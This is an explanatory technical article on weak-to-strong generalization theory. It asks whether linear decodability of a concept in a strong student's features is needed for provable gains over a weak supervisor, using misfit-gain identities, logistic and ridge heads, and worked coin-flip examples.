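# Must a concept be linearly decodable from a strong model for weak supervision to yield provable gains?

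## What is weak-to-strong generalization, and what does it mean for a concept to be linearly decodable?

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model, called the student, is trained only on a weaker supervisor's labels and becomes more accurate than the supervisor. A model is a program that uses many adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input such as a sentence into an output such as "true" or "false". A label is the answer that a person or another model attaches to an input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the labels.

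Researchers study weak-to-strong generalization because they expect people to have trouble supervising superhuman AI. Developers steer language models largely through human ratings of their outputs, and people cannot reliably rate work they do not understand, such as a million lines of complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, proposed an experiment that researchers could run immediately, in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model stands in for the superhuman system.

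### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues trained a small language model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do under ideal supervision, and called this result the ceiling. The tasks were answering yes/no questions adapted from 22 language datasets, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

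Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 72%, and the ceiling model 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student has closed 12 of them, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. A student with a PGR of 1 has learned as well from weak labels as it would have from correct ones, but in this example it would still get 20% of the questions wrong.

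The student beat its supervisor in almost every combination of model sizes. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Results on chess were mixed, and students predicting human preferences usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, an extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

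Those models are now old, and the scores have changed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents working in parallel then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on a production-scale model, the improvement was within the noise. Large gains are therefore possible, but nobody can yet count on them in a new setting, which is one reason to want a theory of when they must occur.

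Such a theory has to explain why the student does not simply copy the supervisor. The student is trained to agree with the supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong, and Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data a naive fit to the weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites some evidence of this from large-scale studies of language models, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain. Burns and colleagues' informal answer was that a strong model already has a good internal representation of the task, so the labels need only bring out that representation. Many of the proofs formalize this by assuming that the true concept is a linear function of the student's internal features.

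### Features, heads and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. The features are the activations from which the model computes its output. (Researchers who study the insides of models often use "feature" for a concept instead, such as sentiment or gender. Here it always means the numbers.)

A linear head turns features into an output by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding up the results, usually with a constant. With features 0.8 and −0.3, weights 2 and 1, and no constant, the output is 1.3. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes the two common ways of adapting a trained model to a new task. One freezes the features and trains only the head. The other, full fine-tuning, trains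 all the weights, so the features change too.

With the features frozen, each choice of head weights gives one function of the input, and the set of all these functions is the span. The student can learn any function in the span but no others, however much data it sees. Full fine-tuning is far harder to analyse because it changes the span, and most of the exact results concern the frozen case.

A linear probe is a linear head used for measurement. The researcher trains it on true labels without changing the model, then checks how well it predicts. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used such probes to take measurements throughout a network. They distinguished what a probe measures from the amount of information present, using the example of a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw computer code. The code holds at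 least as much information, but only the picture would help someone standing in front of the lion. Inside a network, probe accuracy can rise even as information is lost. No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, yet in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the raw image to 31% at the last block of layers, because the later layers had put existing information into a form that a weighted sum can use.

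A concept is linearly decodable from a model when it lies in the span, exactly or up to a stated error.

### Errors as distances

The target concept f gives the correct answer for each input, and g gives the supervisor's label. The supervisor's error is e = g − f. All three can take any numerical value, as a confidence score does. Mean squared error, the usual measure of how wrong predictions are, is the average over inputs of the squared difference between prediction and truth. We write ‖h‖² for the average of h(x)² over inputs x, so the supervisor's mean squared error is ‖e‖².

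Functions can be treated as vectors, with ‖g − f‖² as the squared distance between g and f. Two functions are perpendicular when the average of their product is zero. If both functions average zero, this means they are uncorrelated. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖h + k‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖k‖² when h and k are perpendicular. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) bases its analysis on this squared distance.

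The span is a flat surface in this space. Let P be the operation that takes a function to the nearest point in the span, and let Q = I − P give the remainder, which is at a right angle to the span. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) uses this notation. A linear head that minimises squared error on the labels g, with unlimited data, learns the function in the span closest to g, which is Pg. Because P applies to each term of a sum separately, Pg = Pf + Pe, so the student learns the parts of the truth and of the supervisor's error that its features can express.

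### Three coins

All of this can be computed by hand in a small example. Let u, z and t be three independent fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The student's features are u and z. It has no access to t, which can represent something that influences the supervisor but does not affect the student's features. Li and Cai use three coins in the same way.

The coins and their products (u, z, t, uz, ut, zt and uzt) all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, so the squared length of a combination is the sum of its squared coefficients. Applying P keeps the terms in u and z and deletes the rest. In this example, the target is f = u and the supervisor's labels are g = u + 0.5z + t, so e = 0.5z + t.

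| Quantity | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | ‖e‖² | 1.25 |
| Decoding error, ε | ‖Qf‖², the error of the best head trained on true labels | 0 |
| Student's output | Pg | u + 0.5z |
| Inherited error | Pe, the part of e in the span | 0.5z, with squared length 0.25 |
| Student's error | ‖Pg − f‖² | 0.25 |
| Misfit, M | ‖g − Pg‖², the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels | 1 |
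| Gain | supervisor's error minus student's error | 1 |

The student has copied only the error in z, because it cannot represent the error in t. The gain equals the misfit by a projection theorem that Charikar and colleagues proved for targets in the span.

Suppose the target is instead the product uz, which is +1 when the two coins agree and −1 when they differ. The two features together determine uz exactly, but a linear head cannot decode it. Knowing only one feature doesn't help, because uz is still +1 half the time whatever that feature's value. The product is therefore uncorrelated with each feature, and so with every weighted sum of them. The best linear head trained on true labels has both weights at zero and always outputs 0. Its mean squared error is 1, the worst value ε can take for a ±1 target.

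### Four things that "linear" can mean

Papers use "linearly represented" to mean four different things, and a theorem that assumes one meaning may imply nothing about another.

The target is **an exact linear function** of the features when it equals a weighted sum of them on every input, as 2u − z does. Then Qf = 0 and ε = 0. Charikar and colleagues call this case realizable, and their main theorem assumes it.

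A target is an **approximate linear function** when the best linear head leaves some error ε greater than zero. For example, the target u + 0.1uz has ε = 0.01, because the head can express u but not 0.1uz. Any concept is approximately linear to some degree, so the claim means little without a value for ε.

For a yes/no concept, it may be enough that the two classes are **separable by a linear boundary**, meaning that some weighted sum falls above a threshold for every "yes" and below it for every "no". For example, the rule u + z > 1 perfectly classifies the concept "both coins show +1". Written as a ±1 label, though, the concept equals (−1 + u + z + uz)/2, and a linear head, even with a constant, cannot produce the uz term, so ε = 0.25. The discrepancy can be much larger. If a single feature equals ±1 on 99% of inputs and ±100 on the rest, and the label is its sign, a threshold at zero makes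 no mistakes, but the best linear head has a mean squared error of about 0.96 because the rare huge values force its weight almost to zero. Conversely, with ±1 labels, the squared error is at least 1 wherever the sign is wrong, so a head with decoding error ε gets the sign wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

The product uz fails this test as well. A linear function au + bz + c would have to be positive at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and adding those two conditions gives c > 0. It would also have to be negative at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which gives c < 0. This is the XOR problem, and *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits the impossibility result to Minsky and Papert's 1969 work on the limits of single-layer networks.

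A concept can depend on a single direction in the features, meaning one weighted sum of them, but depend on it nonlinearly, through a curve or a set of intervals. *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (Duch, 2018) gives XOR as an example. If u and z are each ±1, XOR can be written as their product uz, which is +1, −1 and +1 when the sum u + z is −2, 0 and 2. Separating these values takes two thresholds on the sum. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies weak supervision with targets that are nonlinear functions of a single direction, over normally distributed inputs. The nonlinear function is chosen to have no overall linear or quadratic trend along that direction, so every linear function of the input is uncorrelated with the target. A model can therefore have a direction for a concept even when a linear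 head predicts that concept no better than a constant guess.

Whether a concept is linearly decodable also depends on how it is stated. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, reached 99%. As in the coin example, a stone's colour is a product of two facts: whether it belongs to the player to move, and which colour that player has. The result also depends on the dataset. If z is +1 throughout a dataset, uz and u are the same function on it, and uz will look perfectly linear when probed. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer,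 concept and dataset.

### Needed for what?

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still assumes that a strong model's pre-trained knowledge sits in linear subspaces, one for each task, and cites in support a study that extracted such subspaces for over 500 concepts. However, Burns and colleagues found in their original experiments that most of their tasks were not completely linear in the final activations, yet their students outperformed their supervisors under full fine-tuning.

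Linear decodability might be necessary for a proof, meaning that without it nobody can guarantee a gain from what is known about the student and the supervisor. Or it might be necessary for the gain itself, meaning that a student whose features encode the concept nonlinearly never beats its supervisor. The second claim is much stronger, and a single counterexample would refute it. If both are false, the assumption only simplifies the geometry, and other conditions could replace it. In the three coins example, the question is what a student with features u and z can gain from a flawed supervisor when the target is uz instead of u, and what else one would have to know about the supervisor or the training to guarantee that gain.

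## Why does a linearly decodable concept guarantee that the student does no worse than its supervisor?

When a concept is an exact linear function of the student's features, training a linear head on the supervisor's labels can remove some of the supervisor's average squared error but cannot add to it. Charikar and colleagues proved this in 2024 as a special case of a broader theorem.

Their setup freezes the student's features and lets training choose one function, s, from a fixed class, such as all linear heads on those features. The theorem assumes that:

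- the target f is in the class;
- the class is convex, which means that every weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class;
- no function in the class has a smaller mean squared error on the supervisor's labels g than s does.

It follows that

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − g‖²

The left side is the student's error. The right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit M, so the gain is at least M. Because M is a squared distance, it cannot be negative, so the student never does worse than its supervisor.

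### The proof for a linear head

For linear heads the class is the span, and s = Pg.

1. The leftover g − s is perpendicular to every function h in the span. Adding a small multiple ch to the student changes its squared distance from g by −2c⟨g − s, h⟩ + c²‖h‖², where ⟨g − s, h⟩ is the average of the product. If that average were not zero, some small c would make the change negative, and s would not be the closest function to g.
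2. The student's error s − f lies in the span, because s and f both do. This is the only step that uses linear decodability.
3. The supervisor's error is the sum of these two pieces: g − f = (g − s) + (s − f). They are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖².

For a linear head, the gain equals the misfit exactly. Geometrically, the target lies on a flat surface, the supervisor lies above the surface, and the student is the point on the surface directly below the supervisor. The student is therefore closer than the supervisor to every point on the surface, including the target.

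In the three coins example with f = u and e = 0.5z + 0.6t, the supervisor's error is 0.61 and the student's is 0.25. The gain and the misfit are both 0.36.

The student improves on average, but not on every input. When z and t agree, the supervisor's two mistakes add up to 1.1, for a squared error of 1.21. When they disagree, the mistakes nearly cancel and the squared error is 0.01. The student's squared error is always 0.25, so it does worse than the supervisor on the half of inputs where z and t disagree.

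### What each assumption contributes

The theorem requires a convex class that contains the target, and linear decodability is one way to get one. The increasing functions of a single feature also form a convex class, for example, because the average of two increasing functions is increasing. When the target is uz, another option is to give the head that product as a third feature, but the student can then also copy any supervisor error in uz.

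The gain can exceed the misfit when a class is convex but has edges. If training limits the weight on z to between −0.2 and 0.2 in the example above, the student becomes u + 0.2z, with an error of 0.04. The misfit is then 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45, but the gain is 0.57. In the general proof, the straight path from s towards f stays inside the class, so moving along it cannot bring the student closer to g. The angle at s is therefore at least a right angle, and Pythagoras' equation becomes an inequality. For flat classes without edges, *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves equality for a broad family of error measures.

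Without convexity, the student can do worse than its supervisor. Suppose a head can use either u or z but not both, the target is u, and the labels are u + 1.2z. Using u alone gives a squared error of 1.44 on the labels, while using 1.2z gives 1, so training picks 1.2z. The student's error against the truth is then 2.44, compared with the supervisor's 1.44, even though the target was in the class and training found the best fit. But convexity is not always necessary in practice. When Charikar and colleagues passed the head's output through three common nonlinear functions, which makes the class non-convex, the gain in their simulations still followed the misfit.

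The student must also fit the labels as closely as its class allows. Li and Cai give the example of a student that always outputs half the label. If the truth is 1 and the supervisor is perfect, this student outputs 0.5 and does worse than its supervisor. Penalties on large weights and early stopping can shrink a real model's outputs in a similar way. Limited data also prevents an exact fit. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues adds error terms for this and for targets slightly outside the class. Both theorems measure error on the distribution of inputs the student trained on, so neither covers a student later used on different kinds of input.

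### No condition on the supervisor

The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor, whose mistakes need not be random and could even be chosen to mislead the student. Because the guarantee is this general, it cannot be strong. If the labels are −u, the exact opposite of the truth, the student copies them perfectly, and both misfit and gain are zero.

A positive gain doesn't necessarily mean the student has learned anything, either. Suppose the supervisor labels inputs with the coin t, which is unrelated to the target u. The supervisor's squared error is 2. The best the student can do is output 0 every time, which has an error of 1. A head trained on true labels would have no error, so the student has closed half the gap.

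Accuracy can fall even when squared error improves. If positive numbers mean "yes" and negative numbers mean "no", a supervisor with labels u + 1.2z + 0.5ut is right on 75% of inputs. The student learns u + 1.2z, which is no better than guessing, at 50% accuracy, even though it lowers the squared error from 1.69 to 1.44.

The theorem also doesn't require the student to be larger than the supervisor. In one simulation, Charikar and colleagues pre-trained an eight-layer student and a two-layer supervisor on very little data. The two-layer model learned better features, and the student was less accurate than its supervisor. The researchers concluded that "strong" and "weak" should refer to the quality of a model's features instead of its size.

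### Using the misfit to estimate the gain

The misfit depends only on the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, so anyone can measure it without knowing the right answers. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. In simulations with 100 tasks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain and the misfit were nearly equal.

They then tested the idea on predicting properties of molecules, with eight small supervisors and one larger student model. For each supervisor, they subtracted the misfit from the supervisor's error, which according to the theorem gives an upper limit on the student's error. The student with the lowest limit was the best one on two of three datasets. On one of those two, however, that student's limit was −0.89 and its actual error was 1.39. An error cannot be negative, so the exact theorem's assumptions did not hold there.

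Stopping training early to increase the misfit does not help either. The student would disagree more with its supervisor, but the guarantee would no longer apply because the student would not be the best fit.

### Probabilities and cross-entropy

Language models usually answer yes/no questions with a probability. A logistic head computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a probability p with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The weighted sum is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 2 to about 88%.

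Training normally minimises cross-entropy. For fixed labels this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between the label's probability q and the model's probability p, averaged over inputs:

KL(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

KL is zero when the probabilities match, but swapping q and p changes its value. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the theorem to Bregman divergences, which are error measures, including squared error and KL, that obey a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The order of the two probabilities determines what the guarantee covers. In the table, f is the true probability, g is the supervisor's and s is the student's.

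| Student | What must be linear in the features | What training minimises | Error that cannot rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | The target | Squared error on g | Squared error against f |
| One logistic head | The true log-odds | KL(g‖s), the usual order | KL(s‖f), the reverse order |
| Average of k logistic heads | The true log-odds | KL(s‖g), the reverse order | KL(f‖s), the usual order, up to a term that shrinks as k grows |

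**One logistic head.** The possible log-odds form a flat span, so the earlier proof carries over and gives

KL(s‖f) = KL(g‖f) − KL(g‖s)

The two sides differ by the average of (g − s) times the difference between the student's log-odds and the true log-odds. This average is zero because training makes g − s perpendicular to the span, which contains the difference in log-odds.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, point out that Mulgund and Pabbaraju did not establish a guarantee in this direction. For a single logistic head, however, the guarantee follows from applying their general theorem to log-odds. Simulations in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that this relationship holds approximately.

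Suppose the true log-odds are u and the supervisor's are u + t. When u = +1, the true probability is 73%, and the supervisor gives 88% if t = +1 or 50% if t = −1. The student has no access to t, so it learns the average, 69%. The supervisor's error, 0.0936, is the sum of the misfit between student and supervisor, 0.0895, and the student's error, 0.0041.

The reverse order matters because the usual measure, KL(f‖s), penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Suppose the true probability is always 50%, and the student has no constant term and a single feature that equals 1 or 10 equally often. The supervisor gives 95% when the feature is 1 and 99.9% when it is 10. After ordinary training, the student gives 94% and more than 99.9999999% respectively. Its error in the reverse order falls from 0.590 to 0.580, as guaranteed, but its error in the usual order rises from 1.8 to 6.9. Ordinary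 training therefore has no such guarantee when error is measured in the usual order, even if the true log-odds are exactly linear.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju need a convex class of probabilities to guarantee an improvement in the usual measure, and logistic heads do not form one. Suppose one head gives log-odds of 0, 0 and 0 on three evenly spaced inputs, and another gives 0, 2 and 4. Averaging their probabilities gives 50%, 69% and 74%, or log-odds of about 0, 0.80 and 1.05, which do not lie on a straight line as a logistic head's would.

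Their solution is a student that outputs a weighted average of k logistic heads and trains in the reverse order. If the heads avoid extreme probabilities, then

KL(f‖s) ≤ KL(f‖g) − KL(s‖g) + O(1/√k)

where the last term shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. Cross-entropy against the truth falls by the same amount as KL(f‖s). Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved the version for a class that is already convex, which has no extra term. A drawback of averaging heads is that training becomes a non-convex problem and may not reach the best fit.

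Both logistic guarantees require true probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A concept with definite yes/no answers has infinite log-odds, which no head with finite weights can match. If a linear boundary separates the two classes, heads with larger and larger weights come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested averages of 100 heads on four text datasets, with a small GPT-2 model supervising larger ones. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. They attributed much of this shortfall to the target being outside the class, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. When they instead measured error against the predictions of those students, which are in the class by construction, gain and misfit agreed much more closely.

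## What breaks when the concept is encoded nonlinearly?

The proof for a linearly decodable concept uses that assumption once, to show that the student's error lies in the span of the student's features. If part of the target lies outside that span, part of the error does too, and the proof fails at that step. A linear head can then do worse than its supervisor, even when the student's features fully determine the right answer.

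### The gain identity

Li and Cai give an exact formula for the gain with any target and supervisor. The student is the same linear head as before, and it learns Pg.

1. Since g = f + e, the student's output is Pg = Pf + Pe.
2. Subtracting the target f = Pf + Qf leaves the student's error, Pg − f = Pe − Qf.
3. Pe lies in the span and Qf is perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras ‖Pg − f‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖².
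4. The supervisor's error splits in the same way: ‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖².
5. Subtracting the student's error from the supervisor's gives

gain = ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖²

The student does not reproduce the part of the supervisor's error that lies outside the span, but it also cannot represent the part of the concept that lies outside it. The inherited error Pe cancels out of the gain because student and supervisor both make it. If the target is linearly decodable, the second term is zero and the gain equals the misfit, as in the earlier result.

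The second term is the decoding error ε, which sets a floor under the student's error that no supervisor can lower.

### Three worked cases

The student's features are again the coins u and z, and it has no access to t.

| Target f | Supervisor's error e | ‖e‖² | Student's error | ‖Qe‖² | ε | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uz | 0.5u | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| u + 0.3uz | 0.5z + 0.6t | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
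| u | 0.5z | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the target is uz, the student fails even though the supervisor's labels, uz + 0.5u, have the right sign on every input. The student learns only the supervisor's error, 0.5u, whose sign matches the target's half the time. Better labels would not help, because even a head trained on uz itself outputs 0 everywhere.

The performance gap recovered is misleading here. The supervisor is right on 100% of inputs, while the student and the ceiling model, which can only guess, are each right on 50%. The formula gives (50 − 100)/(50 − 100) = 1, normally a perfect score. The measure makes sense only if the ceiling model is more accurate than the supervisor, and a large decoding error can make it less accurate.

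A student with these features can still outperform a bad enough supervisor on uz, but its error is always 1 + ‖Pe‖², so it never beats a constant guess of 0. A useful gain therefore requires some of the concept to lie in the features' span.

In the second case, most of the concept is linearly decodable. The student learns u + 0.5z. It misses the target's 0.3uz term, which adds 0.09 to its error, but it also drops the 0.6t term of the supervisor's error, which removes 0.36. The net gain is 0.27, even though the concept is not exactly linearly decodable.

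In the third case, the target is linearly decodable, but the supervisor's error is linear in the same features, so the student reproduces the labels u + 0.5z exactly and gains nothing.

The first case does not arise when the XOR of two features is linearly decodable, because the product uz is then in the span. *Compressed Computation* (2025) finds this in a small network that computes logical combinations of its inputs, and cites an observation by Marks that directions for the XOR of two features are common in trained models. However, a larger span also lets the student copy more of its supervisor's errors. Training the features as well as the head is another solution. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a two-layer network that can represent a concept perfectly, although linear models do no better than chance on the concept's hard examples.

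### Necessary for what, and sufficient for what?

The second case shows that a gain is possible without exact linear decodability, and the third shows that exact linear decodability does not guarantee a strictly positive gain. A linear head beats its supervisor if and only if ‖Qe‖² > ε.

Exact decodability is necessary for a stronger guarantee, that the student will do no worse than its supervisor for every possible supervisor. If ε is above zero, this guarantee fails for a perfect supervisor, because there is no supervisor error for the student to remove and the student still loses ε. It also fails for any supervisor whose errors all lie in the span. So for this kind of student, relaxing the assumption of exact decodability requires some condition on the supervisor instead.

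The supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine how much the student gains. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.61 and the decoding error ε is 0.09, as in the second case. If the supervisor's whole error is a multiple of z, the gain is −0.09. If it is a multiple of t, the gain is 0.52. Li and Cai prove that every value in between is possible, so when ε is above zero but below the supervisor's error, these two numbers cannot even determine whether the student improves. They settle the question only when the supervisor's error is already below ε, because no linear head on those features can then beat the supervisor.

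The size of the decoding error ε still matters. For small ε, Charikar and colleagues and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* both prove bounds with an added term of order √ε.

A large gain also doesn't mean the student is good, because the gain can grow just because the supervisor gets worse. If the supervisor's error in the second case were 0.5z + 2t, the gain would rise from 0.27 to 3.91, but the student would be the same, with an error of 0.34.

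### Why the misfit misleads

If the target is in the span, all of the student's disagreement with its supervisor moves it towards the truth. Charikar and colleagues describe this misfit as "in the correct direction". If the target is outside the span, the student also disagrees with the supervisor where the supervisor is right.

The part of the labels that the student fails to fit is g − Pg, which equals Qf + Qe. It mixes lost truth with shed error, and the misfit is the squared length of the mixture. Li and Cai's correction is

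gain = M − 2⟨f, g − Pg⟩

where ⟨f, g − Pg⟩ is the average, over inputs, of the truth multiplied by the unfitted part of the label. In the first case the unfitted part is uz, which is the truth itself. The average is 1, so a misfit of 1 corresponds to a gain of 1 − 2 = −1. In the second case the unfitted part is 0.3uz + 0.6t, and the misfit of 0.45 is made up of 0.36 of shed error and 0.09 of lost truth. The 0.09 has to come off twice, once because it was never a gain and once because it is a loss.

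The misfit can still measure the gain accurately when the target is not linearly decodable. Suppose the target is u + 0.3uz and the supervisor's labels are u + 0.5z + 0.6t, so neither the supervisor nor the student captures the uz term. The supervisor's error is 0.70 and the student's is 0.34, so the gain is 0.36. The misfit is also 0.36, because the student's predictions differ from the labels only by the 0.6t term. In general, the misfit equals the gain when the unfitted part of the labels is uncorrelated with the truth. It overstates the gain when the labels contain information about the concept that the student's head cannot represent.

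We cannot tell from the supervisor's labels alone which of these situations applies. Suppose the labels are u + uz, so the student learns u and the misfit is 1. If the truth is u + uz, the supervisor was perfect and the gain is −1. If the truth is u − uz, the supervisor's error is 4, the student's is 1, and the gain is 3. Li and Cai construct two targets with these same gains for which the supervisor is wrong in both cases. They prove that any method of predicting the sign of the gain without true labels must be wrong at least half the time for one of the two targets, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs and any number of trained students.

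Linear decodability removes this ambiguity by making the correction term zero. Otherwise, a modest set of true labels is enough to estimate the missing quantity, since it is only an average of the true label times g − Pg. The closer the gain is to zero, the more labels it takes to determine its sign. In Li and Cai's analysis, halving the distance from zero roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

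Charikar and colleagues deliberately produced the most extreme version of the problem by swapping the roles in their simulations, so that models with good features supervised models with poor ones. The supervisor's labels were then close to the truth, and almost all of the misfit came from the student failing to reproduce correct information in them. The misfit now measured how much worse the student was than its supervisor, the reverse of the original result.

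Their molecule experiments give similar but weaker evidence. In all 24 combinations of supervisor and dataset, the misfit overstated the gain on average, and in five of them the resulting limit on the student's error was negative. The correction term would produce this pattern if the supervisors captured information about the molecules that the student's linear head could not express. Limited training data would also produce it, because random errors in the head's weights tend to increase the misfit and reduce the gain. These results therefore do not show how much of the gap comes from nonlinearity.

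### Yes/no labels

The gain identity is about squared error, and some of it changes when the question is how many yes/no answers the student gets right.

Suppose u and z are independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sign of uz. A linear boundary can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. For example, the rule "yes only if both are +1" is wrong only when both are −1. The combinations are equally likely, so a linear head can reach at most 75% accuracy and cannot beat a supervisor who is right more often than that. Ordinary training doesn't reach even 75%, because minimizing squared error or cross-entropy on correct labels gives the head zero weights, and it then does no better than chance.

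A linear head can be more accurate when trained on flawed labels than on correct ones. Suppose the supervisor labels an input "yes" only if both coins show +1, which makes it right 75% of the time. A linear head with a constant term learns (−1 + u + z)/2 from these labels. Its sign matches the supervisor's label on every input, so it is also right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the head trained on correct labels. Its squared error is higher, though, at 1.75 compared with 1.

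The 75% limit depends on how common the four combinations are. If both coins show −1 on only 4% of inputs and the other three combinations each make up 32%, a linear boundary can reach 96% accuracy. If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, at random and independently of the input, its errors average out with unlimited data and the student's head learns the 96% boundary. The student is then 16 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor, even though no linear boundary separates the concept, so linear separability is not necessary for a gain in accuracy either.

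A student can also have a higher squared error than its supervisor without being less accurate. For the concept "both coins show +1", a student with a perfect supervisor has a squared-error gain of −0.25 but still gets every answer right.

For a student that outputs probabilities, the guarantees from Mulgund and Pabbaraju also assume that the student's class contains the target, and a version of the first case shows why. Suppose the true log-odds are uz and the supervisor's are uz + 0.5u. A logistic head on u and z learns to ignore z and predict 60% when u is +1 and 40% when u is −1. The true probabilities are 73% when u and z agree and 27% when they differ. The supervisor's KL error is 0.024 in either order of the two probabilities, while the student's is 0.13 in the usual order and 0.14 in the reverse order. Reversing the order therefore makes little difference here, although it restored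 some of the guarantees when the true log-odds were linear.

### Ridge heads

In practice, training often penalises large weights. A ridge head minimises the squared error on the labels plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. When the features are fair, independent coins, the effect is to multiply the ordinary head's output by r = 1/(1 + λ), so the student learns rPg instead of Pg. Its error is then

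ε + ‖rPe − (1 − r)Pf‖²

The decoding error ε is still there, because shrinking the output does not take it outside the span. No choice of λ helps the student express uz. What changes is the other term. Expanding the square gives

r²‖Pe‖² + (1 − r)²‖Pf‖² − 2r(1 − r)⟨Pe, Pf⟩

The first part is the inherited error, which is now smaller. The second is the error added by shrinking the truth. The third is a cross term that the ordinary head does not have, and it can be positive or negative. If the supervisor exaggerates, its error points in the same direction as the truth, and shrinking the output partly cancels the exaggeration.

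If f = u, the labels are 1.5u and λ = 1, then r = 0.5 and the supervisor's error is 0.25. The student outputs 0.75u, so its error is 0.0625 and the gain is 0.1875. Without the cross term, the student's error would come out as 0.3125, a loss instead of a gain. Li and Cai prove that, among learners whose output depends linearly on the labels, only exact projections like P make the cross term vanish for every target and every error.

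A small penalty can also produce a gain in the third case, where the student copied u + 0.5z and gained nothing. With λ = 0.25, the student outputs 0.8u + 0.4z, and its error falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The cross term is zero, and the gain comes from shrinking the mistake, which reduces the error by more than shrinking the truth increases it. With λ = 1, the same student would have an error of 0.3125, worse than its supervisor's.

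The penalty also makes the result depend on how the features encode a concept, not just on whether the concept lies in their span. In the network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, a linear head can decode both a single input and the XOR of two inputs, but it needs considerably larger weights for the XOR. A ridge head would therefore tend to favour the single input, and a student could lose much of an XOR concept that an unpenalised probe decodes perfectly.

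## How much departure from linearity can the guarantees tolerate?

Few real concepts are exact linear functions of a model's features, so a useful guarantee has to survive some decoding error ε. Charikar and colleagues proved a second theorem for this case. It also drops the assumption of unlimited data, and lets the student train on n inputs labelled by the supervisor. If the student's class is convex and all outputs stay within fixed limits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

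‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − M + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4))

where C measures the complexity of the class, and O(√ε) means at most some constant times √ε when ε is small. The gain is therefore at least the misfit M minus three penalties.

### Where the penalties come from

The exact theorem does not apply to a target outside the class, but it does apply to the closest function inside it, which for a linear head is Pf. The proof first compares the student and the supervisor with Pf, then replaces Pf with f. By the triangle inequality, each replacement changes a distance by at most √ε. Errors are squared distances, and (a + √ε)² = a² + 2a√ε + ε, so a term in √ε appears. Written out for a linear head, the whole penalty is

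2ε + 2√(ε‖e‖²) + 2√(ε‖Pe‖²)

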